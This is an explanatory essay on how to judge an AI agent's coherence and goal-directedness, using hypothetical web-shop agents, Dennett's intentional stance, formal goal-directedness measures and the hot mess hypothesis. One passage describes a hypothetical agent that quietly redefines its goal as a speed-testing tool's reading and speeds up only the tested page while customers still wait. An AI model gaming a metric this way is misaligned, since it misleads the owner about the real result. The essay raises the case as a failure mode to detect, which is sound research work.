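# Terminal and instrumental levels in judging whether an AI agent is coherent

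## Ultimate aims, subgoals, plans and the question of coherence

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by reading files, running commands, checking the results and choosing what to do next. Researchers who study the safety of such agents often ask whether an agent is coherent, meaning roughly whether its behaviour as a whole makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. The answer bears on a well-known argument that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Coherence is hard to judge because an agent can keep one ultimate aim while dropping one plan after another, so it can look erratic to someone who examines its plans and steady to someone who examines its aim.

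As a hypothetical example of this difficulty, two agents each look after a web shop whose pages take 3.4 seconds to load, and each has five days to bring that below 2.0 seconds.

Agent A starts by compressing the product images, which cuts the load time to 3.2 seconds. It then measures the remaining delay and finds that little of it comes from images. Most of it comes from the server building every page afresh for every visitor. So A turns to caching, which means storing finished pages and serving the copies, but finds that the hosting supplier's storage limit rules this out. A then rewrites the slowest of the database queries that fetch each page's prices and stock levels, which brings the load time to 2.7 seconds. On the fourth day the supplier lifts the limit, and A goes back to caching and finishes at 1.8 seconds.

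Agent B also starts with the images. After a few hours it puts the originals back and sets up caching. Then it removes the cache and rewrites some queries. Then it restores the old queries and begins compressing the same images again. B takes no measurements between these changes, and neither the supplier nor the shop's owner tells it anything. At the end of the five days, no compressed image has gone live and the pages load in 3.4 seconds, as they did on the first morning.

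Both agents tried three different plans, changed plan three times, and went back once to a plan they had left. An observer who knows only the order of the plans (images, caching, queries, caching for A; images, caching, queries, images for B) has no grounds for calling one agent sensible and the other a mess. Counting plan changes can even favor the wrong agent. An agent that compressed images for five days and never measured anything would have no plan changes and so rank as the steadiest.

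A and B differ in coherence because of what each agent had learned before it switched plans, and whether the new plan kept or destroyed the work of the old one. A list of plans includes neither fact. The final load time also differs between them, but it measures success rather than coherence. If the supplier had kept its limit, A might have ended at 2.7 seconds and missed the target, but its conduct would have been just as coherent.

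### Goals, plans and levels of description

A *terminal goal*, or ultimate aim, is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, is what an agent pursues because it serves another goal. Agent A's terminal goal is a load time below 2.0 seconds by the end of the fifth day. Its instrumental goals are smaller images, a working cache and faster queries.

A *plan* is the sequence of steps the agent currently intends to take towards a goal. Plans are rarely complete. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes intending to fly home on Sunday before he has decided how to get to the airport. His other plans limit his options. Because he is meeting a friend in the afternoon, he can't take the afternoon limousine and has to choose between a cab and a bus. He is filling a gap in his plan, not changing it. Agent A does the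 same when it decides, halfway through its work on the database, which query to rewrite next. It would be a mistake to count such decisions as changes of plan.

Economists and engineers often describe goals with a *utility function*, a function that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A very simple one will do for Agent A: u(o) = 1 if outcome o has the pages loading in under 2.0 seconds by the deadline, and u(o) = 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each plan the score

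EU(plan) = Σ p(o | plan) · u(o),

where p(o | plan) is the probability, by the agent's own lights, that the plan leads to outcome o, and then takes the plan with the highest score. With this u, the score is just the probability of meeting the target. Suppose that on the first morning A gives image compression a probability of 0.6, caching 0.5 and query rewriting 0.3. It compresses images. Its measurements then push the figure for images down to 0.05 and the figure for caching up to 0.7, so it switches. The supplier's limit takes caching to zero, which leaves queries on top, and when the limit goes, caching leads again. These numbers are invented, but they show where the movement lies. The probabilities p changed three times and the function u did not change at all.

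The *level of description* is the kind of fact an observer uses to describe an agent: its terminal goal, its subgoals, its plans or its single outputs. At the level of the terminal goal, one sentence describes Agent A's whole week. Its subgoals changed three times, and its plans changed each time too. At the level of single outputs, there are perhaps several hundred commands, most of which have nothing visible in common. "Agent A kept changing" and "Agent A never changed" can therefore both be true, because they describe the agent at different levels. A judgment about whether an agent is coherent is incomplete unless it states which level it applies to.

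In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals, his term for terminal goals, from change, because they are more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps working toward them. He adds that this argument applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more. On this view, Agent A's behavior over the week is competent pursuit of a fixed aim. An agent that defended its plan to compress images as stubbornly as its aim of fast pages would be worse at achieving that aim.

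### Whether a goal is terminal

A reader could fairly object that nobody wants a load time below 2.0 seconds for its own sake. The shop's owner wants it because slow pages drive customers away, wants customers because they bring in money, and wants the money for some further reason. Agent A, too, may want fast pages only because it wants to do what the owner asked.

Philosophers disagree about where such chains end. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that what counts as terminal depends on one's starting point. A hedonist may take happiness to be the terminal goal, while a deontologist, who judges acts by rules of duty, may take it to be acting in accordance with a moral law. The researchers prefer a more operational notion for their own purposes, in which an agent can set, reset and change its goals as its environment or capacities change.

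Behaviour may not settle the matter either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on how AI systems learn what people want, opens with an example in which an AI assistant sees a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may simply like vegetables better, or she may care about her health and think vegetables are good for it. Her choice fits both explanations, but the assistant would need to know which is true to decide what to serve her if she learns that the vegetables are bad for her. According to the paper, the methods commonly used to learn a person's goals fail to separate her ends from her means, and in some environments an agent that treats means as ends produces very bad outcomes. In a mild version of this problem, an agent in the shop that had come to value small images for their own sake would behave just like Agent A on the first day. The two would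 differ only when the measurements came in, because the measurements would give this agent no reason to stop.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental goals still works well enough for describing an agent's reasons at a given time. On the third day, A is rewriting queries to make the pages faster, and nothing in that week's work gives a further reason for wanting faster pages. Faster pages are therefore A's terminal goal for that week. Calling the goal terminal doesn't imply that it is ultimate in some deeper sense or that A will always have it.

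### Three properties that share one name

With these terms in hand, the word "coherence" turns out to cover at least three properties.

An agent has *terminal coherence* when one set of mutually consistent terminal goals explains its behaviour throughout the period observed. The set may be large, and the goals in it may be odd. Agent A has terminal coherence because a single terminal goal explains its behaviour throughout that period.

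An agent has *fit between levels* when its subgoals and plans serve its terminal goal, given what it believes, and do not undo one another. The condition about belief matters for cases like A's opening plan, which was poor because images mattered little, but which served the goal given what A knew at the time. Bratman's work on human planning makes two similar demands. A person's plans should be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, and the person should fill them in with enough detail about means to be able to carry them out. He calls failure to meet the second demand means-end incoherence.

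An agent has *plan stability* when it keeps a plan until it has sufficient reason to reconsider it. Bratman treats this as a separate requirement because deliberation takes time and plans become linked to other plans, so a person who kept reopening every decision would gain little from making any. On his account, someone who comes to believe that a plan is impossible has to reconsider it, while someone who learns that the theatre tickets cost more than expected only has an occasion to do so. Agent A faced both situations. The supplier's limit made caching impossible, whereas the end of the limit only made caching worth reconsidering. In a later summary, Bratman (2016) describes consistency and means-end coherence as norms on an agent's plans at one moment, and stability as a norm on how those plans develop over time.

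Agent A has all three properties. Agent B plainly lacks two of them, because its plans undid each other and it dropped each plan for no reason. It is harder to say whether B has terminal coherence. Everything it worked on is a standard way to speed up a web page, so the goal of fast pages explains its choice of projects, but not why it kept tearing them down. The answer depends on how much of B's behaviour a goal has to explain before an observer may attribute that goal to B.

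The properties can also fail more or less one at a time. Suppose an agent switches between caching and queries every hour, having learned nothing new, but keeps all the work it has done on each. Its aim is constant and its efforts add up, so it lacks only plan stability, and the switching wastes time. A second agent follows a single unrevised plan all week. The plan includes much useful work on the database, but also a nightly job that compresses the images and a morning job that restores the originals. This is a failure of fit, and counting plan changes would not detect it. A third agent works well until the third day, when it reaches 2.7 seconds. Then, without being told anything, it stops caring about speed and starts rewriting the product descriptions, with an orderly plan for doing so. Its plans serve its current goal at every hour, but it has lost terminal coherence, unless one invents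 a compound goal to cover the whole week, such as speed until Wednesday and prose afterwards.

People who argue about AI and coherence do conflate these properties, and some of them have noticed this. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant distinguishes having a specific, well-defined aim from not being made up of parts that push in different directions. The participant adds that an agent with very convoluted values could still be highly coherent in the second sense. The participant's example of real incoherence, which closely resembles Agent B, is a person who keeps making and abandoning the same sort of commitment, despite a track record that should have prompted a different approach.

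The distinction matters for the hot mess hypothesis, the conjecture that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed it in 2023, supported it with a small survey of expert opinion, and inferred from it that building very capable AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. Whether this follows depends on which kind of coherence declines. If more intelligent agents lose terminal coherence, the inference has some support, because no single wrong goal would govern a system's behaviour for long. If they lose only plan stability, a system with a wrong goal would keep pursuing it but change its methods too often. A loss of fit falls between these cases, because the system would keep its aim but some of its efforts would cancel out.

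An agent can also look less coherent without having become so. A more intelligent version of Agent A would take more measurements, discover more obstacles and think of more alternatives, so it might well change plan six times where A changed three times. An observer who judged it by its plans would rate it less coherent. Later measurements of AI models do not by themselves remove this ambiguity. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2023 proposal with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between repeated runs, a fourth quantity distinct from the three above. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author conceded that calling this "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and said that other notions of coherence, which they had not studied, are relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to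 pursue the goals people intend.

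## Reading an agent's aims from its behaviour: the intentional stance

To decide whether Agent B, which kept undoing its own work, had the goal of making pages fast, an observer needs a rule for attributing goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one in *True Believers* (1981), and later researchers have built it into measures of AI agents. On his view, a system has whatever beliefs and goals appear in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and having them involves nothing more.

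### Three ways of predicting a system

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works out what the system consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that a system has a certain design and predicts that it will work as designed, ignoring what it is made of. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and then the observer has to go back to physics.

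The *intentional stance* is the one that attributes goals to a system. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Under Dennett's rules, the observer credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that someone the system trusts has misinformed it. The observer starts with a list of basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. Naming a basic desire usually ends a series of "why?" questions, so the basic desires serve as terminal goals. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate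 when the facts require it.

An observer can use the intentional stance to predict what Agent A will do. An agent that wants fast pages and has learned that the server causes most of the delay should try caching. An observer who also knew about the supplier's storage limit could predict that A would give up caching once it discovered the limit.

Such predictions are seldom exact. In a typical chess position the rules allow many moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and someone using the intentional stance can narrow the prediction to those, though not always to one. They can't predict a share trader's exact orders either, but they may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett considers this imprecision a strength, because the prediction holds however the details change.

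He illustrates the point with an Earthling and a Martian who hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs Gardner asks for some wine to be picked up on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian is a perfect physicist who has never thought of human beings as having goals. He makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a great many details, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so miss another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction and relies on the driver to deal with whatever happens on the way.

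### Varied means as evidence of an aim

William James had used the same feature to distinguish minds from mechanisms in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon finds another route, climbing over the wall if necessary. Romeo's end is fixed and his path changes as needed, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it ends at the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way.

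If James is right, a change of plan can be evidence that the aim has stayed the same. Romeo and the filings behave alike until something blocks the direct route, and then only Romeo finds another. The supplier's limit blocked Agent A's direct route, and Agent A also found a way around it. An agent that never met an obstacle would have given an observer less evidence of its aim.

Reaching the same end by varied paths is evidence of an aim when the path changes in response to obstacles in a way that the aim would predict and no simple rule about the immediate surroundings would. Variety alone proves little. A drunk wandering across a lawn takes many different paths, but his turns have no connection with where the walls around him are. A river does go round a boulder, but it can't run uphill for a while to get over a ridge, so a rule about the slope at each point predicts its course as well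 as any goal would.

Dennett accepts borderline cases of the intentional stance and treats the difference between them and clear cases as one of degree. The stance works a little on lightning, somewhat better on a thermostat, and so well on people that daily life depends on it. An electrician once explained to him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, and this was useful advice for protecting a water pump. The degree also affects how specific a goal the observer may attribute, because the behaviour of a system with more means fits fewer goals. Someone could connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the level or the speed equally well, so its states are hardly about temperature. A system that could also see people shiver, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather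 stripping would be of little use for anything except keeping a room warm.

### What makes an attributed goal more than a story

An observer could abuse the intentional stance by describing a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The lectern stays where it is, so every prediction comes true. Dennett replies that the observer already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the attribution adds no predictive power.

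On this reply, a good enough physicist would never need the stance, but Dennett denies that goals therefore depend on the observer's ignorance. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective matter. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses pictures made of dots to explain what this objective matter is.

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones and so on, which produces five black squares, and random errors flip some of the dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of the exceptions usually takes fewer. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The pattern fades as the errors increase. An efficient code needs about 73 bits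 for the exceptions if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 if a quarter are wrong, and it saves nothing if half are wrong.

The log of an agent's commands is a series of this kind. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits to record an event that the observer gave probability p, so the more probable a goal makes the agent's actual commands, the fewer bits it takes to record them.

The format matters as well. If the same 900 bits appeared as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, a person would probably see no pattern, although it would still be there. A bare list of an agent's plans is worse because it leaves out what the agent had learned before each change, and a reader can't recover that from the list the way they could turn the digits back into dots.

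Dennett accepts that two interpretations may predict behaviour about equally well, and that the stance gives no stable interpretation of people who contradict or deceive themselves. He holds that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Agent B wanted fast pages.

### Agent or device

Two groups of AI researchers have turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of description against each other. A device description states what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available step towards it. Each gives a probability to the behaviour observed. If the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

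P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The researchers tried this on a triangle that they steered through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but made mistakes at some rate. Under the device hypothesis, it chose each move using only its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so lower is better, and a gap of 7 means odds of roughly 1,100 to 1.

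| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another (model allows one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
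| The same steps (model allows goals to change) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The 66-step journey shows that a goal can predict an agent's behaviour well even when the agent pursues it badly, so incompetence alone doesn't prove that B lacks the goal.

The two rows about the change of balloon describe the same path. An observer who assumes that an agent has a single goal concludes that the triangle is a device, while one who allows occasional changes of goal concludes, with overwhelming odds, that it is an agent. The second observer still can't call the triangle terminally coherent, because it pursued first one thing and then another. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate such systems, makes a similar distinction by listing goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time as different dimensions.

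Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on which goals and mechanical rules the observer considers and how likely each seems beforehand. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves clearly counts as an agent, even without look-ahead search, because a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

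### Goal-directedness as a gain over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with pure guessing, rather than with predictions based on a mechanism. It defines a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming that it optimises that function.

To calculate the score, the observer first chooses which variables count as the agent's decisions and which outcomes the utility function covers. For every level of success the agent could reach, the observer then takes the policy (the rule that links observations to actions) that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent except a goal and a degree of competence. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts best:

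MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π is the agent's real policy, m ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies, d is the option the agent takes, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all the agent's decisions.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy also gives this a probability of 0.8, and its predictions score −0.50 on average in natural-log units, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. Their scores are equal because the measure depends on how strongly the cheese's location affects the mouse's choice, regardless of whether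 the mouse approaches or avoids it. In bits, 0.19 and 0.69 become 0.28 and 1.

When many policies would do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to, so it gets a lower score. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for reaching the region fell as the region grew, even though every policy they tested was optimal.

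They also prove that if an agent's decisions can influence its target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. Agent A could affect the load time only by changing the shop's files and settings. Its behaviour therefore looks at least as directed towards some state of the files and settings as towards speed, and the measure can't show which of the two A wanted for its own sake. Small images, however, were one of several routes to speed, and A pursued them only while it thought the images were slowing the pages. A subgoal that an agent wants only in some circumstances predicts its behaviour over a whole week poorly, and the aim behind it predicts better, which is a formal version of James's point about Romeo.

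A score of this kind depends on the utility function, or on the set of functions the observer searches for the best one. It also depends on which variables the observer uses and how finely they divide the outcomes. The situations the agent happens to meet matter too, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their opening moves lead them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence a set of variables provides. A low score may only mean that the observer looked at the wrong variables.

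### The same ten choices, described twice

A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of variables can matter. An agent makes ten decisions, each between two edits to a web shop. One edit would make the pages faster and the other wouldn't. An observer who supposes that the agent wants fast pages gives the faster edit a probability of 0.9 each time, and the agent picks it all ten times. Guessing would have given each choice 0.5. The gain is

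10 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 8.5 bits,

so the goal makes the observed choices about 357 times as probable as coin-tossing does.

The agent made five of the edits with a text editor and five with a script. Either tool would have worked for any of the edits. A second observer records only which tool the agent picked. The goal of fast pages doesn't help predict that choice, so each tool gets a probability of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the gain is 10 × log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 bits.

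Both observers watched the same agent do the same things. The second could truthfully report that its choices looked random, but would be wrong to infer that it had no aim. If the agent had used the editor all ten times, the second observer could have made the reverse mistake and inferred an aim from a strong regularity that had nothing to do with the agent's actual aim.

The first observer's result is fairly sensitive to exceptions. If the agent had picked the slower edit once, the gain would have dropped to about 5.3 bits. Two slower edits would have reduced it to about 2.1 bits, and three would have made the prediction worse than guessing. An observer who adjusts the 0.9 to fit the agent's choices, as MacDermott and colleagues do, never gets a gain below zero. If the agent had picked the faster edit seven times out of ten, this observer would use 0.7 and still gain 1.2 bits.

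### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The main objection to reading aims from behaviour is that, unless the observer is restricted to sensible goals, some goal will fit any behaviour. Rohin Shah made this point in a 2018 post about coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising a utility function. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to every other history, and the agent maximises its expected value perfectly. If that were enough for terminal coherence, every agent would be terminally coherent, including Agent B, whose week maximises a function that rewards compressing the images, restoring them, setting up the cache, removing it and so on to the last command.

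Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) found a deeper version of the problem. An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it plans, and an observer sees only the behaviour. B may want fast pages and plan badly. It may want exactly the sequence it produced and plan perfectly. It may want the opposite of what it produced and choose the worst means every time. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All four explanations fit the record. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the reasonable one, because any correct account of an agent's wants and planning must contain enough information to reproduce its behaviour, and the absurd accounts need hardly more than that. To work out what the agent wants, the observer has to assume something about how it falls short of rationality.

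#### Simple goals

Still, a preference for simplicity rules out the made-to-order utility function. A function that lists B's several hundred commands is as long as the log, so it compresses nothing. Dennett makes a similar point in a footnote about describing one of his pictures with the single letter "F". The letter works only because the receiver already has a copy of the picture, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long. For goals, Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write the goal down.

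The rule works in their scheme because they assume in advance that the agent takes the best available step except for a certain share of mistakes, which leaves only the goal to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann call for this kind of assumption about rationality. It suits a triangle in a maze, but Agent B's failures look more like a habit of forgetting than occasional slips, and a model based on the wrong kind of mistake could lead us to attribute the wrong goal.

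Measuring ability separately can reduce the dependence on such assumptions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent can do in controlled conditions, then works out the best behaviour open to an agent with those abilities, and compares the agent's actual behaviour with that. An observer could give B two separate small tasks, one to measure a load time and one to leave a finished edit in place. If B managed both, inability would no longer explain its behaviour during the week.

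#### A description fixed in advance

MacDermott and colleagues block the made-to-order function in another way. They let the observer define the utility function only over outcomes, such as positions in a grid, and not over the agent's own actions. Without this rule, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the top score, because it is perfectly directed towards its own actions. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would reveal little for the same reason. An observer who also names the outcome before looking at the record cannot tailor it to the behaviour. The owner's instruction to both agents fixed "load time at the end of the fifth day", so that outcome is a fair choice for both.

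But the answer then depends partly on how we describe the agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what it takes for a mouse to want cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or only an end to its hunger. In general, they see no good way to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that pursues the same goal with an extra condition. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a goal-directedness score reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

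They are right that the score concerns a fit, and Dennett could agree. But that doesn't make the score arbitrary, because once an observer has chosen the outcomes and the options, any other observer can check the gain in bits. The problem of the extra condition is also less serious for judging whether an agent is coherent than for judging exactly what it wants. "Under 2.0 seconds" and "under 2.0 seconds for customers in this country" may both fit A's whole week, but whichever is right, A pursued one goal throughout.

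#### Choices not yet seen

A goal that an observer has made up to match past behaviour doesn't help predict future behaviour. The utility function built from B's log ranks one exact sequence above all others, so it can't be used to predict what B will do after the log ends. By contrast, an observer who hypothesised during the first three days that Agent A's goal was fast pages could have predicted, before the supplier lifted its limit on the fourth, that A would go back to caching if that became possible.

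Whether A's goal predicts agent B's behaviour depends on the level of description. Suppose the observer again uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. All four times B picked its next project, it chose one that could speed up the pages, which adds 4 × 0.85 ≈ 3.4 bits. All three times it could keep or undo work already in place, it undid it. Undoing the work had a probability of 0.1 under that goal, so these choices subtract 3 × 2.3 ≈ 7 bits. At the level of projects, B looks like an agent with A's goal, but when the undoing is included, the goal predicts B's choices worse than a coin flip would. If the observer adjusted the probability to fit the record, all seven choices together would give only about 0.1 bits. Agent A made the same number of project choices and kept its finished work, so the goal predicts its behaviour at both levels.

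#### A blocked route

The most informative test is to interfere with the agent and see how its behaviour changes. James's wall is such an experiment, and the supplier's limit was an accidental one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. A spurious goal fits the agent's behaviour in familiar conditions only because it usually goes together with the true goal.

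An observer could deliberately separate the means from the end. If the owner forbade any change to the images, an agent that wanted fast pages should turn to the cache or the queries, while an agent that had come to value small images should look for a way round the ban. The owner could also achieve the goal by other means, such as moving the shop to a much faster server overnight. Agent A should then check the load time, find it under 2.0 seconds and stop. An agent that kept compressing images would show that speed was never its reason. Because this second test gives the agent the end without the means, it addresses the weakness that the theorem about intermediate variables exposed.

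No finite set of tests covers every situation, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested may lead to different behaviour in the next. It isn't clear what an observer could look for inside the agent to tell such goals apart. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that many different sets of numbers can realise the same goal. This is weak evidence about large models, since the networks were tiny and the classifier saw only their raw numbers. The researchers concede that the classifier's limits may have caused the failure, although they got the same result with two types of classifier.

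Interference could also test an explanation of Agent B's behaviour that involves no change of goal. B may keep no memory from one working session to the next. Each session, it reads the instruction to speed up the pages, finds unfamiliar changes on the site, restores the original as a precaution and begins one of the standard remedies. This explanation comes from the design stance, and it predicts both the choice of projects and the undoing. The owner could check it by leaving B notes about what it had done and why. If B then kept its work, it would have had the goal of fast pages in every session, and the fault would lie in its memory between them. If it read the notes and undid the work again, there would be very little reason to attribute that goal to it.

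## Goal hierarchies: when a changed subgoal is consistent with a fixed aim

Once an observer has good reason to think that Agent A wants fast pages, they can ask whether the changes beneath that aim make sense in its light. It helps to draw the agent's goals as a tree. The terminal goal sits at the top, and the agent pursues each goal below because it believes that this serves the goal above. On the first morning, part of A's tree might look like this:

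- load time below 2.0 seconds
  - smaller images, because A believes that images cause much of the delay
    - a good compression program, because A believes that the images need one
  - a working cache, because A believes that building each page afresh also takes time
    - more storage, because A believes that the stored pages will need room

Every link in the tree depends on a belief. If A gives up that belief, it has no reason left to pursue the subgoal or anything it wanted only for the sake of that subgoal. When A found that images mattered little, it also lost its reasons for comparing compression programs, testing them on sample photographs and doing the other tasks on that branch. One measurement can remove twenty items from an agent's to-do list, and an observer who counted these as twenty changes of mind would be wrong, because the agent changed its mind only once.

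Human goals seem to work similarly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research which finds that people often keep a goal while switching actions as circumstances change. The tree is still a simplification, because one subgoal can serve several goals. If the extra storage would also hold the shop's backups, A could reasonably still want it after giving up on the cache.

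### Four kinds of change

A change in what an agent is working towards can come from at least four places.

| What changed | Example | Evidence for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| The means to a goal | A turns from images to caching | A learned something about the means beforehand, and would turn back if later measurements contradicted it |
| The precision of a vague goal | Told to make the shop "fast", an agent settles on 2.0 seconds for a visitor using a phone | Everything that meets the new goal meets the old one, and the agent drops the figure if the owner says it misses the point |
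| The priority among terminal goals | An agent that wants both speed and sharp pictures stops giving up sharpness for speed | In the same situation, with the same information, it trades one for the other at a different rate |
| The terminal goal itself | An agent stops caring about speed and rewrites the product descriptions | It passes up speed even when speed costs nothing, and no news about the means brings it back |

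Adopting a new means or making a vague goal more exact is fully consistent with a fixed aim. Agents that learn may often need to make their goals more exact. Kanwal and Tran cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form goals provisionally while acting and adjust them in response to the results. But an agent can replace a goal while appearing only to clarify it. Suppose the agent decides that "fast" means that a speed-testing tool reports less than 2.0 seconds. It could meet this goal by speeding up only the page that the tool loads, leaving customers to wait as long as before. That outcome would satisfy the new goal but not the old one, so the agent has done more than make the old goal precise.

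Shifts of priority are harder to detect because an agent can move its effort without changing its priorities. An agent that wants pages to load in under 2.0 seconds and also wants sharp pictures may spend three days on speed and then turn to the pictures. If pages were loading in 1.8 seconds by then, more speed had no value to it, and both choices fit the same utility function. To find a real shift, the observer has to recreate the earlier situation and offer the agent the same trade. If it gave up a little sharpness on Monday to make pages load a tenth of a second faster, but refuses the same trade on Thursday on an identical copy of Monday's site, its priorities have probably changed.

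According to Kanwal and Tran, hunger and arousal reliably change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and some economists model this with a utility function that depends on the person's state. Such a function can restore a single consistent description if the same state always brings the same priorities. Otherwise, the observer is only recording the changes after they happen.

### The arithmetic of Agent A's first switch

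When Agent A first switched, from images to caching, its probabilities changed but its utility function did not. An observer can also calculate what A gains by being ready to switch, using rounder figures that, like the earlier ones, are invented. Suppose A assigns a utility of 100 to success and 0 to failure, and either plan reduces its utility by the same amount, c.

Before measuring, A gives image compression a 0.6 chance of success and caching a 0.4 chance, so compression is worth 60 − c and caching 40 − c. After measuring, A gives compression a 0.1 chance and caching a 0.5 chance. Compression is now worth 10 − c and caching 50 − c, so A prefers caching by 40 points, whereas it had preferred compression by 20.

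In one sense A's preferences haven't reversed, because both times A preferred the option with the better chance of fast pages. Decision theorists call a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each a *lottery*. On Monday morning "compress the images" referred to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of fast pages, and after the measurement it referred to one with a 10 per cent chance.

The readiness to switch also has a value that can be calculated. Suppose A knew beforehand that the measurement had a 0.625 chance of putting most of the blame on the images. That result would raise their chance of success to 0.9 and lower that of caching to 0.34. The other result, with a chance of 0.375, is the one A actually got. These figures fit A's opening estimates, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6 for images, and the same sum for caching gives 0.4. An agent that measures and then takes the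 better plan can expect

0.625 × 90 + 0.375 × 50 = 75,

less the cost c. An agent that measures and compresses images regardless can expect 60, less the same cost, which is what it would have had without measuring. The measurement is worth 15 points to an agent that will act on it and nothing to one that won't.

### Consistent preferences and money pumps

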